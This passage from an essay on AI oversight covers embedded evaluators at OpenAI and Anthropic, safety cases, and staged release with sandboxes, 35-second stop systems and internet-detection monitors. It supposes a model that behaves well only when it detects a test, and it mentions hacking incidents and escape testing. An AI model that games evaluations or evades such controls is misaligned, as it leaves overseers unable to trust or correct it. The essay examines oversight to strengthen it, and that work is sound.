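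OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but thought the programme fell short of the promise.

#### Independence and cost

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

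Embedded evaluators do lack authority. They can embarrass a company but can't block a release. Engineers at the company that made the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets opposed its last launch in 1986, but managers overruled them. Still, outside scrutiny has already made a difference. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found its fourth hacking incident while assembling records to share with METR.

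The size of the job supports Gyges's point about staff. Anthropic's later search of 481 million records flagged 9.2 million for closer review. Six people reading one record a minute, eight hours a day, would need almost 13 years to read those. Anthropic had Claude review them instead. Even evaluators with full access will therefore often depend on the company's tools, and sometimes on the model they are checking.

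Secrecy also limits what readers can conclude. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first report with the greater access, discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. For that report, Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public, a broader right than the one it had announced in October.

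Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" may be premature because researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. An accountant can apply published rules to a company's books, but METR has to use its judgement, which outsiders can't check without seeing the evidence.

Embedded evaluators can find out whether the tested model is the one in use and whether the company's measurements are sound. They also make it more likely that somebody will act on a bad result, mainly through publicity. They don't increase the number of trials, and if a model behaves well only when it detects signs of a test, its results may mislead them as easily as they mislead the company.

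### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to use by staff and another before public release.

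Suppose the case claims that a model can't reach the internet during training. It might cite the network's design, the results of attempts to break out, and a test of the system that stops a runaway job. A reviewer can then ask what would make each piece of evidence misleading. If Anthropic and its testing partner had needed similar evidence that their cybersecurity exercises were offline, they might have found the open connection.

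A written safety argument can still be wrong, as the one for the Therac-25 was. A long argument can also be weaker than it looks. If a conclusion needs five independent claims, each 95 percent likely to be true, there is only a 77 percent chance that all of them are. A safety case can require a company to state all six conditions behind its tests, and reviewing it helps with one of them by giving somebody a formal occasion to act on a bad result. The other five are only as well supported as the evidence in the safety case.

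### Staged release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into three stages. In the first, research, the model runs in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the seal. In the second, staff use the model while OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors it closely. In the third, OpenAI releases the model to customers, with safeguards against misuse and misalignment.

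OpenAI can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and its monitors halt a job automatically if they detect that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

Staged release helps meet more of the six conditions than any other remedy. Staff and early customers use the actual product for real work, and the number of trials grows with every stage. To escape detection, a model that behaves well only in tests would have to keep behaving well through months of ordinary use. But a company's own programmers may not use the model as a lonely retiree would, and people still have to recognise failures.

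A stop system that works in 35 seconds is useful only after a person or a monitor has noticed the problem, which may take a long time. The hacking incident that Anthropic found in August had happened in January. The outside commentary on Anthropic's risk report also mentions a gap in one of the company's chemical and biological weapons filters that went unnoticed for eleven months.

Even with perfect monitoring, a staged release can reveal a rare harmful fault only after it has harmed someone. Suppose a fault causes harm once in 100,000 conversations. A first stage of 10,000 conversations would probably miss it. By the 3/n rule, the company needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once, and it should expect three cases in that many. Any rare fault will occur about three times on average in a stage large enough to give a 95 percent chance of revealing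 it.

Those three cases are only records in a file during a replay, but in a staged release they happen to real people. A company can apologise for three flattering answers. But if three agents wipe a hospital's records, or three people get working instructions for a weapon, the harm is too serious to accept as a way of finding a fault. Protection against that kind of harm has to be in place before the first stage begins.
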